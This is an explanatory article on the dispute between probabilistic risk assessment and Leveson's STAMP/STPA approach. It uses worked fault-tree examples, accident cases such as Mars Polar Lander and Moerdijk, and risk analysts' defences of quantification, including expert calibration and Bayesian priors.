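# The dispute between STAMP and probabilistic risk assessment over whether accident risk can be quantified

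## What probabilistic risk assessment calculates and how STAMP explains accidents

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to work out how hazardous technology, such as a reactor, an aircraft or a chemical plant, could harm people. In a PRA, which some industries call quantitative risk assessment or probabilistic safety assessment, analysts calculate how likely and how severe accidents are by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them. In STAMP, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not any part of the system has failed. Engineers who apply it produce design requirements rather than probabilities. Leveson doubts that anyone can meaningfully quantify the risk of many modern accidents, and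 risk analysts disagree with her.

### The three questions

Most PRA rests on a definition that two American engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyse a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The answers form a list of scenarios. Each line of the list is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage, and the risk is the whole set:

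R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a last entry, N + 1, for everything the analysts have not thought of. Analysts assign it a probability as they do for any other entry, and the main evidence for that probability is that nothing of the kind has happened yet.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts fill in the list with two kinds of diagram. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) sets out the usual procedure. The analyst first identifies initiating events, which disturb the system's normal operation. An event tree runs forward in time from each initiating event, branching wherever a safeguard can work or fail, until every path reaches an end state such as "no harm" or "loss of crew". A path's frequency is the frequency of its initiating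 event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path, given the earlier branches.

The branch probabilities often come from fault trees. Here the analyst starts from one unwanted event, say "emergency cooling fails", and works backwards to the basic failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures any one of which is enough. For independent events A and B the arithmetic is:

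P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When the probabilities are small, the last product hardly matters and analysts often just add.

A hypothetical chemical tank loses its normal cooling once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. Emergency cooling then has to start. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both feed through one valve. Each pump fails to start with probability 0.02, and the valve sticks shut with probability 0.001. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004) or the valve sticks, a combined probability of about 0.0014. If emergency cooling fails, a relief valve should open and vent the tank. If the relief valve also fails, which has a probability of 0.01, the tank bursts.

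| Scenario after loss of normal cooling | Frequency per year | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling starts | 0.1 × 0.9986 ≈ 0.1 | none |
| Emergency cooling fails, relief valve opens | 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.99 ≈ 0.000139 | $1 million |
| Emergency cooling fails, relief valve fails | 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.01 = 0.0000014 | $100 million |

The table is a small set of triplets. Adding the frequencies from the bottom up gives what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve. On this curve, damage of at least $100 million occurs about once in 700,000 years, and damage of at least $1 million about once in 7,000. They preferred the curve to the common formula "probability times consequence" because the formula can give very different scenarios nearly the same value. Here, the vented tank costs about $139 a year and the burst tank about $140, although the burst does about 100 times as much damage.

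The plant's owner can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money. Adding a third pump would cut the chance of losing emergency cooling from 0.0014 to only about 0.001, because the shared valve would remain. Halving the valve's failure probability would cut it to 0.0009. Squaring 0.02 is valid only if the pumps fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables both pumps, would violate that assumption. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two similar valves on redundant lines, with the same manufacture, duty and surroundings.

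### From missile programmes to reactor licensing

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in 1962 to study the launch controls of the American Minuteman missile. According to a story that Stamatelatos and colleagues call legend, an early calculation gave the Apollo moon landings such a poor chance of success that NASA stopped calculating such probabilities until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

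The nuclear industry adopted them instead. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first PRA of nuclear power plants. One of its charts showed accidents with 1,000 or more deaths occurring about once per million reactor-years for nuclear power and about eight times per century for man-made disasters of all kinds. Critics attacked the comparison, and Stamatelatos and colleagues think the criticism had some merit. The figure for man-made disasters rested on plenty of statistics, whereas the nuclear figure involved a good deal of judgement and was uncertain by orders of magnitude, which the chart did not show.

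Regulators now use PRA to set targets and to judge changes. Under the NRC's safety goals, a plant should add no more than a thousandth to its neighbours' risk of death from other causes. For people within a mile of the site boundary, that means a risk of early death below 5 in 10 million per year. Because estimates of deaths are so uncertain, the NRC's day-to-day work uses estimates of failures in the plant itself, chiefly how often the reactor core would be damaged. When a plant's owner asks to change the terms of its licence, the NRC treats the calculated risk as one of five considerations, alongside older principles such as safety margins and layered defences. It calls this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Britain's Health and Safety Executive states its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, as bands. It considers a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000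 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, unacceptable in all but extraordinary circumstances, and a chance below 1 in a million insignificant.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of failure

The dispute over WASH-1400 was partly about what its numbers meant. In response, Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They defined the probability scale by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded has that its number will be 632 or lower, and it means the same degree of confidence when applied to a horse race or a reactor accident. An analyst who does not know a frequency can then assign probabilities to its possible values. This replaces the single risk curve with a family of curves, which lets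 the analyst state, for instance, 90% confidence that accidents of a given size happen no more often than a given rate.

Analysts today usually distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In the tank example, uncertainty about whether a pump will start next time is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether its long-run failure probability is really 0.02 is epistemic and can be reduced by evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the pump fails once in 100 starts or once in 20, and then sees 50 starts without a failure. The probability of that record is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 at the lower failure rate and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 at the higher one. Using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the engineer raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 89%,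 although the next start may still fail. In a full PRA, analysts assign a probability distribution like this to every uncertain input and run the whole model many times with values drawn from those distributions, which gives a range of results.

The pump figures describe random hardware failure, which is caused by physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will fail, but data on similar pumps give a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification, design, manufacture or procedure, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. If the program that starts the pumps mishandles one rare combination of sensor readings, it will do so every time, and adding a second pump that runs the same program won't prevent the failure. The frequency of such a failure depends on how often the combination occurs rather than on wear.

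### Safety as a control problem

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander to a flaw of this kind in 1999. The spacecraft used engines to slow its final descent, and its software had to shut them down at touchdown, when sensors in the landing legs signalled contact with the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors would also give a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recounts that the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, but its engineers had started it early to even out the processor's load. The software registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, although the sensors, legs and software had all behaved as specified.

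Many safety engineers would call such a loss a systematic failure, because the fault lay in the specification, whereas Leveson says that no component failed, because each one met its requirements. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) contrasts component failure accidents with accidents that arise from the interactions between parts, which the sociologist Charles Perrow named system accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) starts from the premise that engineers need an accident model that covers both.

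That model, STAMP, treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to the whole system and can't be found by inspecting the parts separately. The system therefore needs controls to keep the parts' behaviour and their effects on one another within limits. These limits are called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce them. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include redundant equipment, interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulation, insurance and company culture. STAMP still includes component failures, as one of the ways control can break down.

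The basic unit in STAMP is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, issues control actions to a controlled process, often through actuators such as valves or motors, and receives feedback about the process, often through sensors. The controller needs a rule for choosing actions (the control algorithm) and a representation of the process's state (the process model, or in a person the mental model). Many accidents happen because the process model no longer matches reality. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains the loss of the lander in these terms. Vibration from the legs produced a false touchdown signal, which led the computer's process model to show the craft as on the ground. The control algorithm then issued the correct command for a craft on the ground, which was to switch off the engines.

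Real systems consist of a hierarchy of many such loops. Air traffic controllers direct flight crews, who direct the aircraft's automation, which moves the flaps and brakes. Managers, regulators and legislators are above the controllers, each with their own control actions and feedback, which is often much slower.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for finding dangerous gaps in these loops before an accident happens. Leveson and Thomas explain it with the wheel brakes of an airliner.

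The analysts and the system's stakeholders first agree which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. The analysts then name the hazards. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under some environmental conditions, and it must be something the designers can influence. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so their hazard is the release of radioactive material, not its drift towards a town. Kaplan and Garrick use the word more broadly, counting the ocean itself as a hazard and crossing it in a rowing boat as a risk. For the airliner, one hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and a more specific version is that it slows down too little after landing. The analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft decelerate at a certain rate within a certain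 time of landing.

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure. The flight crew can brake by hand or arm the autobrake, an automatic function in the brake control unit, which operates the hydraulic brakes. For each controller, the analysts list its responsibilities, the actions it needs to carry them out, and the feedback it needs to keep its process model accurate. To brake on landing, the autobrake needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which might come from switches that detect weight on the wheels. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment.

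In the third step, the analysts examine every control action for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A command is an unsafe control action if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong duration would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas maintain that a control action can be unsafe in only these four ways. The analysts again derive the constraints by inverting what they have found, in this case the unsafe control actions.

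| Fault in the brake command | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the autobrake |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | No braking during the landing roll, though the crew has armed the autobrake | Must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Given | Braking during a normal take-off | Must not brake during a normal take-off |
| Mistimed | Braking begins too long after touchdown | Must begin within a set number of seconds |
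| Wrong duration | Braking stops while the aircraft is still too fast to taxi | Must continue down to a set taxiing speed |

The numbers here, in seconds and speeds, are limits on behaviour, whereas a probabilistic requirement for the same brakes limits the chance that they fail. Leveson and Thomas quote one from a civil aviation guideline, which requires the probability of losing all wheel braking during a landing or an abandoned take-off to be below 5 in 10 million per flight.

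The last step is to find loss scenarios, the causes that could produce an unsafe control action or stop a safe one from being carried out. The analysts work backwards from the unsafe action. For example, an armed autobrake might not brake on landing because its process model still has the aircraft in the air, as no touchdown signal has arrived. The signal could be missing because the wheels are skimming over water on a wet runway, a filter delays the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing has left the sensors in conflict, or a sensor has broken. The analysts list the broken sensor, a random hardware failure, alongside the design flaws. They then suppose that the autobrake does send the command and look for reasons why the aircraft might still not slow down, such as low hydraulic pressure.

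A case like this occurred in Moscow in 2012, when a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. As a result, its thrust reversers, which turn engine power into braking, would not deploy. The pilots, expecting the reversers to work as usual, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

Finding scenarios depends more on the analyst's imagination than the other steps do. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers may get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

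Analysts do not estimate likelihoods in any of the four steps. They produce a list of constraints and a list of scenarios, each traceable to a hazard and a loss, which designers use to write requirements, choose safeguards and plan tests. Leveson and Thomas call STPA "a worst-case analysis method". In the tank calculation, a relief valve that works 99 times in 100 made a burst a hundred times rarer. In STPA, a backup braking system does not remove any unsafe control actions from the autobrake's list, because the backup might fail. The people who commissioned the analysis can still rank the losses by how much they care about each, and the constraints and scenarios then follow that order, which reflects severity alone.

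## Leveson's case against probabilistic risk assessment

Leveson accepts some probability estimates but disputes the step from them to the probability of an accident. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she accepts that estimates cause little controversy when a system's design and use closely resemble those of the past and engineers have enough data. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she also accepts that engineers can calculate how far redundancy reduces the chance of a hardware failure. But she argues that many modern accidents come from design errors, software, human decisions and management, for which analysts have no comparable failure rates.

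### Where the chain starts

Analysts must choose where an event tree starts. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson discusses a PRA of an offshore oil platform whose deck rests on a steel frame called the jacket, which stands on a foundation. The platform's analysts assumed that a catastrophic failure could begin in any of these three parts. They also treated the three starting points as mutually exclusive, meaning that only one of them could start a given accident.

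She calls these starting points arbitrary. A foundation might fail because the builders used inferior materials, perhaps because the budget was short or government oversight was lax. An analyst who starts the tree at the foundation leaves out these causes, or at best includes them in the foundation's failure probability, where nobody can see them or act on them. She also quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that pressure to produce more for less gradually creates the conditions for an accident, until some ordinary variation in a person's behaviour triggers it. He thought that without that trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident. If he is right, the frequency of any single initiating event is a poor guide to the frequency of the accident.

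The assumption of exclusivity has a different fault. It leaves out the scenario in which the foundation, jacket and deck all fail together. A company that skimped on materials for the foundation may have skimped on the jacket and deck too, so one large wave could break all three. If anything, the assumption makes the total probability slightly too high, because adding overlapping probabilities counts the overlap more than once.

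Assuming that the causes of an accident are independent produces figures that are far too low, because it lets analysts multiply several small probabilities together. Leveson borrows the name "Titanic coincidence" for the result. The Titanic was going too fast, without a proper watch for icebergs and with too few lifeboats, and its crew had held no lifeboat drills. The belief that the ship could not sink probably contributed to all four conditions, so multiplying their probabilities would wrongly suggest that the passengers had been extraordinarily unlucky. The collision also happened at night, which made the iceberg hard to see and was one reason the radio operator on a nearby ship was asleep. Leveson applies the same reasoning to the 1984 disaster at the Bhopal pesticide plant, where several safety systems were out of action at once.

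### Accidents in which the parts work

Analysts could correct a bad independence assumption and still miss accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson's lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, describe a US Navy pilot who was helping to ferry missiles. As a planned test, the pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Failure rates for the launcher and the computer would not have helped predict this, since both did what their designers intended.

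The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is a larger case. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose above its limit, an automatic system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, because liquid must not enter a flare. Closing the route also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson stresses that the protective equipment worked as designed. An analyst could have known the exact failure probability of every safety device in the plant and still not have foreseen the explosion.

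Leveson argues that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) accounts for design errors only indirectly, through their effect on the failure probabilities of components, and usually leaves them out where no component fails.

### The relief valve

Leveson's clearest example comes from a 1987 US Air Force safety handbook. The system had a relief valve that an operator could open if the pressure rose too high, and a second valve as a backup. To decide whether to use the backup, the operator had to know whether the first valve had opened. One day the operator sent the command to open the first valve. The position indicator and the "open" light both lit up, but the valve had stayed shut. The operator believed it was open and did not open the backup, and an explosion followed.

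Investigators found that the indicator circuit detected whether power had reached the valve, not the valve's position. The lights had shown only that the operator had pressed the button. Analysts had earlier done an extensive PRA of the design and correctly given a low probability to both valves failing together, but they had not considered the wiring.

Invented numbers show the size of the mistake. Suppose that each valve fails to open once in 100 attempts, independently of the other. When the pressure rises too high, the PRA gives:

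P(explosion) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

With the wiring as built, an operator who trusts the lights never learns that the first valve has stuck and never tries the second. The backup might as well not exist:

P(explosion) = 0.01

The system is 100 times as dangerous as the calculation suggests. The PRA would also mislead anyone who used it to plan improvements. Replacing the backup with a valve that fails only once in 1,000 attempts would cut the calculated probability to 0.00001, but the real probability would stay at 0.01.

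Could the analysts have put the flaw into the calculation? They could have assigned a probability *q* to the wiring being wrong:

P(explosion) = q × 0.01 + (1 − q) × 0.0001

A *q* of only 1% roughly doubles the original answer, and a *q* of 10% multiplies it by about 11. The result depends heavily on *q*, which data on sticking valves cannot help determine. Kaplan and Garrick would let an analyst assign *q* anyway, as a statement of confidence. Leveson considers the probability of this design error unquantifiable, and she thinks trying to measure it is pointless in any case. If engineers knew enough about such flaws to measure them, she writes, "it would be better to fix them than to try to measure them".

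Leveson argues that analysts cannot assign a probability to the wiring problem until somebody thinks of it, and that once somebody does, an engineer can look at the circuit and correct it, so the probability no longer matters.

The dilemma leaves out the case, common in engineering, where people suspect a kind of flaw without knowing whether a particular system contains it. Leveson herself writes that wiring an indicator in this way is common and has played a part in a surprising number of accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed that a valve had been ordered shut when it was stuck open. Someone with good records of such cases could make a rough estimate of how often new designs contain the flaw. Because this repair is cheap, the sensible response would still be to check the circuit. The dilemma is less convincing when finding the flaw is expensive or the only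 available repair is partial, because then somebody must decide how much effort to put into the problem.

In her 2024 slides, *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, Leveson reworks the example by placing a computer between the operator and the valves. The software repeats the flaw in the original wiring: it records the first valve as open as soon as it has sent the command, and shows it as open to the operator. She also lists scenarios that appear in an STPA of the system but not in her fault tree. The operator might be busy with another emergency and not read the pressure gauge, or the gauge might be wrongly calibrated.

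Leveson's explanation is that a fault tree is the result of an analysis, a record of the failures somebody thought of, rather than a model of the system. The control diagram in STPA includes the feedback from the valve to the operator, so the analysts have to examine it. The arithmetic of fault trees would allow an analyst to add a branch for a misleading indicator, but she criticises the method for giving the analyst no particular reason to look for one. She doesn't claim that STPA is complete either, and the same slides include the caveat that there are always unknown unknowns.

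### Old data and new systems

A PRA also needs its past data to fit the system under study. Leveson points out that failure rates taken from older systems reflect the designs and management decisions of the time. A new design feature, or a computer that takes over active control, may make the old rates useless. She suggests that every PRA should describe the conditions behind its probabilities, so readers can check whether those conditions still hold.

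In the 2019 article, Leveson goes further and calls the past a poor predictor of the future. People usually build a new system because the existing ones no longer satisfy them, so the new system is largely meant to be different. Even if a system's design never changes, its surroundings and the way people use it will, and she holds that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as this happens.

Moerdijk also fits this argument. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Leveson recounts that everyone involved believed a runaway reaction was impossible. An analyst relying on the original tests would have had reasonable evidence that its probability was close to zero.

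Leveson's most striking numerical example is the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. According to her, the estimate was one battery event in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000. At the estimated rate, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours is 0.0052 and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The observed rate, one event per 26,000 hours, was nearly 400 times the estimate, although two events are too few to measure the rate precisely.

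### Judging what nobody has counted

When analysts have no data on a cause, they must leave it out, ask an expert or invent a number. Leveson thinks they often either omit the cause or pull a number "out of the air for convenience". She compares omitting it to the old joke about the drunk who lost his wallet across the road but searches under the streetlight because he can see better there. Analysts similarly focus on hardware because they have data on it.

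Asking experts is no great improvement, in her view, because people are bad at estimating likelihood. Here she draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and the research that followed them. Leveson describes several biases that could distort a risk estimate:

- People pay more attention to information that supports what they already believe, which makes them overconfident in their forecasts.
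- They judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind, so that news coverage can affect their estimates.
- For an event without a track record, they try to imagine how it could happen. If no plausible story occurs to them, they take the event to be very unlikely.
- They often stop looking once they have found one cause. If that cause is unconvincing, they underestimate the event, because they never reach the more convincing causes.
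- They notice sudden, dramatic causes more readily than slow, cumulative ones.
- They avoid thinking about possibilities that are stressful or that conflict with their other goals.

Most, but not all, of these would make an estimate too low. People also tend to judge an outcome combined with a likely cause as more probable than the outcome alone, which is mathematically impossible. This error can raise an estimate, so a reviewer can't correct expert judgements by increasing them all by a fixed factor.

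Leveson uses the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter as a practical example. The official safety assessment for an upgrade of the aircraft used a risk matrix, a grid on which assessors place each event by severity and likelihood. The assessors rated the loss of the flight information shown to the pilots as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was redundant and the programmers would follow a rigorous process. Leveson objects that redundancy protects against parts wearing out but not against design errors. Rigorous programming does not protect against mistaken requirements, which she says are the source of almost all software-related accidents.

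The assessors also considered each loss separately and gave a relatively low likelihood to a loss of external communications. The 1994 accident in which American F-15 fighters shot down Black Hawks involved such a loss. When Leveson's group applied STPA to the helicopter, it found what she calls realistic and relatively likely scenarios for every failure the assessors had dismissed as improbable.

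This is good evidence that the assessors overlooked important causes, but weaker evidence that their ratings were wrong, because her group did not measure how often its scenarios occur. A risk matrix is also a much cruder tool than a PRA with fault trees and uncertainty ranges, so a risk analyst could agree with most of her complaints about the matrix and still defend PRA.

Leveson's argument from bias applies more widely than she usually suggests. She acknowledges that the same biases affect risk estimates made without probabilities. To counter them, she proposes searching for causes in a structured way, considering worst cases, and asking whether something could plausibly happen instead of how likely it is. A risk analyst could adopt the structured search and still use probabilities.

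### What people do with a low number

Leveson considers overconfidence the most dangerous result of PRA. Engineers who have a very low risk estimate may stop looking for design errors. In the 2024 slides, Leveson responds to people who say they need a risk number by asking why they need it and whether a bad number is worse than none.

As evidence against relying on calculated probabilities, Leveson cites a report by Follensbee on five accidents and one near-accident involving large transport aircraft. Someone had calculated the probability of each event as one in a billion or less. In several cases, people had concluded from the calculation that they did not need specific protection against the event. Leveson adds that investigators commonly find that engineers had identified the hazard behind an accident but left it uncontrolled because they thought it too unlikely.

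Her longer list of systems with a calculated accident probability of one in a billion or lower is less convincing. It includes Chernobyl, Fukushima, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but she does not give the individual calculations or say whether the figure is per hour, per flight or per year. It is also unclear where the figure for Challenger came from if, according to the story about Apollo, NASA had stopped making such calculations before that shuttle.

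Leveson also points out that engineers make their most important choices early in a project, before they have the detailed design needed to calculate a likelihood. By the time the design is that detailed, changing it is expensive and may introduce new faults. She argues that analysts then come under pressure to show that the system is safe. She cites the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which criticised the safety work for trying to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might be unsafe.

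### Three claims in one

These arguments lead to three different conclusions, which Leveson often states together: that the probabilities do not exist, that they may exist but nobody can estimate them, and that they would not help even if somebody could. Leveson comes close to stating all three on a single slide from 2024, writing that there "are no probabilities" for design errors and software, that people are "TERRIBLE" at estimating risk, and that engineers should use something other than likelihood.

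| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Design errors do not happen at random | The probability does not exist |
| Analysts choose starting points arbitrarily and assume that failures are exclusive or independent | Nobody can estimate it |
| Analysts leave out design errors and unsafe interactions | Nobody can estimate it |
| Past data describe a different system | Nobody can estimate it |
| People judge likelihood badly | Nobody can estimate it |
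| Engineers should fix a known flaw | It would not help |
| A low number makes people overconfident | It would not help, if the number is wrong |
| The number arrives too late to shape the design | It would not help |

Only one argument supports the claim that the probabilities do not exist. Leveson writes that many of the errors that lead to accidents "are not stochastic", meaning that they do not occur by chance, so a probability cannot describe their likelihood. The wiring error in the relief valve example fits this description, because it was present every day. But the first valve stuck only sometimes, so the explosion still had a probability, which was 0.01 in the invented figures. The presence of the wiring error, however, has no obvious frequency.

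The claim also fits poorly with the rest of Leveson's case. If an accident has no probability, no estimate of it can be too low, yet she repeatedly accuses analysts of underestimating. She writes that assuming independence on the Titanic leads to a large underestimate "of the true risk". The comparison of the 787's battery estimate with its record likewise presupposes a rate that the estimate got wrong. Leveson was more careful in 2015, when she called probabilities for unsafe software and operator error difficult to determine, "and perhaps impossible".

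The claim with the most support is that nobody can estimate these probabilities, but the arguments for it vary in strength. A careful analyst can, at least in principle, add a missing scenario or model a shared cause, but can't collect data on a system that nobody has built or avoid relying on human judgement when there isn't enough data.

The claim that risk estimates would not help depends partly on the estimates being wrong. An accurate low estimate would be a good reason to spend money elsewhere, so the danger of overconfidence comes from inaccuracy, not from quantification itself. The rule about fixing flaws applies even when the estimates are accurate. The engineers would still have had to rewire the miswired indicator if they had estimated its danger perfectly.

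## The risk analysts' defence of quantification

Risk analysts accept much of this criticism. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) lists four things that PRAs handle badly or not at all: human errors during an accident, failures of digital software, safety culture, and errors of design and manufacture. The paper, which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2004, is a defence of PRA. Apostolakis worked at the same institute as Leveson and advised the NRC on reactor safety.

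Some risk analysts defend quantification on the basis of what a probability means, while others argue that engineers can use the calculation even if its total is wrong. A more recent group, mostly in Norway and Italy, would change what analysts report alongside the number.

### Probability as a statement of knowledge

Leveson's claim that design errors have no probability assumes that a probability describes something in the machine. Kaplan and Garrick thought it described what the assessor knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The snake, like a wiring error, was not random, but the risk still depended on who was assessing it. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*,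 Flage, Aven and colleagues quote Apostolakis's blunt version from 1990: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." On this view, analysts can still use probability when data are scarce, because its purpose is to express that kind of uncertainty.

Leveson's misleading valve indicator shows what an analyst could gain. Suppose inspectors have examined 200 similar control panels and found six whose lights show the command instead of the valve's position. Before anyone has looked at the new panel, an analyst can give the flaw a probability of about 3%. With the earlier invented figures, the chance of an explosion each time the pressure rises too high becomes:

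0.03 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0004

That is four times the original answer. If 20 such pressure rises are expected in the plant's life and an explosion would cost $10 million, the possible flaw adds about $59,000 to the expected loss. An inspection that reliably finds the flaw is worth paying for if the inspection and the repair together cost less than that.

On this definition, a one-off design flaw can have a probability, so Leveson's claim that none exists fails. The definition does not answer her charge that people estimate such probabilities badly, since an assessor can be very confident in a foolish belief. Kaplan and Garrick expected evidence to constrain assessors, and wrote that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment of the risk.

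Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, doubt that this holds in practice. Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability, and when data are scarce the choice of starting point affects the answer. For a rocket that has flown ten times without a loss, one standard way to express initial ignorance treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives an 8.3% chance of losing the next flight. Another, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 4.5%. Both choices are defensible. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe repeating the calculation with a range of such starting points. If the results all lead to the same decision, the choice of starting point doesn't matter. If they don't, the analyst can give bounds but has no good way to average the results.

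### Testing the experts

When there are no records of similar panels, the starting probability has to come from experts, who are directly subject to the biases Leveson lists. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expert opinions essential and controversial. She would consult several experts and ask them only about the parts of a system they know well. A metallurgist might estimate the chance that a weld cracks at a given pressure, but not the chance that the plant explodes. Analysts combine the estimates, which at least prevents the error of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone. When the experts disagree, analysts can weight their answers by credibility or bring the experts together to compare their sources and reasoning.

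Analysts can also measure credibility. In a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke named the classical model, experts first answer test questions whose answers the analysts know and the experts do not. For each quantity an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Over 20 questions, the true answers should therefore fall about once below the low value, nine times between low and middle, nine times between middle and high, and once above the high value. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, and might see five answers in each of the four places. Analysts measure the mismatch between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *p*:

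I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here I is about 0.51. Analysts multiply it by twice the number of questions and compare the result with the chi-squared distribution. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 7,000 tries, and that probability is the calibration score of the expert being assessed. Since anybody can be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, a second score rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, though analysts can set it to zero if the expert's calibration is too poor.

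This is a serious answer to the charge of bias if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. Analysts can write test questions about corrosion rates or leaking valves because somebody has measured them, but they cannot find 20 questions with known answers about whether an unprecedented design contains a flaw nobody has imagined.

### What engineers do with the calculation

Apostolakis gives little importance to the total probability of an accident. He writes that the lower the probabilities in a report, the more suspicious experienced analysts become. They look instead for the scenarios that contribute most to the risk and for the uncertainty around them. He gives the example of the auxiliary power units on the space shuttle orbiter. Engineers using a traditional qualitative method had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. Analysts using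 probabilistic risk assessment later found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and that two of those 20 were not on the list.

He also gives cases that count against two of Leveson's complaints. One is that analysts produce the numbers too late to affect the design. At the Tooele incinerator, built to destroy chemical weapons, analysts worked during construction and found that the largest risk to workers came from vapour that could collect and ignite in an airlock feeding the furnace. Engineers then added a vent, and the plant limited how long any item could stay in the airlock.

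The other complaint is that a calculated probability makes people overconfident. Before the Reactor Safety Study, nuclear engineers believed that severe core damage was extremely rare and would always be catastrophic. The study's analysts estimated that it would occur once in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, far more often than expected, though with milder consequences in some cases. They also found that radioactive material could bypass the containment building by a route that traditional analysis had missed.

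When probabilities are doubtful, a ranking of scenarios can be more reliable than the total risk estimate, because an error that raises or lowers every probability by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. But an error in one scenario's probability can change the order, and a scenario missing from the analysis, such as the miswired valve indicator, is not ranked at all.

Apostolakis relies on older methods for the causes on his list of weaknesses. He credits PRA analysts with not rushing to assign failure rates to software, and relies instead on extensive testing and diverse programs. Other risk analysts object that leaving software out amounts to assuming that it never fails. He also relies on testing, along with equipment qualification, to protect against design errors. He takes some comfort from an NRC study of cases in which nuclear plants reported breaching their design basis in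 1998, since only 1% of them had any safety significance. The study covers errors the plants had found, but Leveson worries mostly about errors that remain undetected. Apostolakis says that decisions also draw on the traditional requirements, and admits that no formal method exists for combining those with risk numbers.

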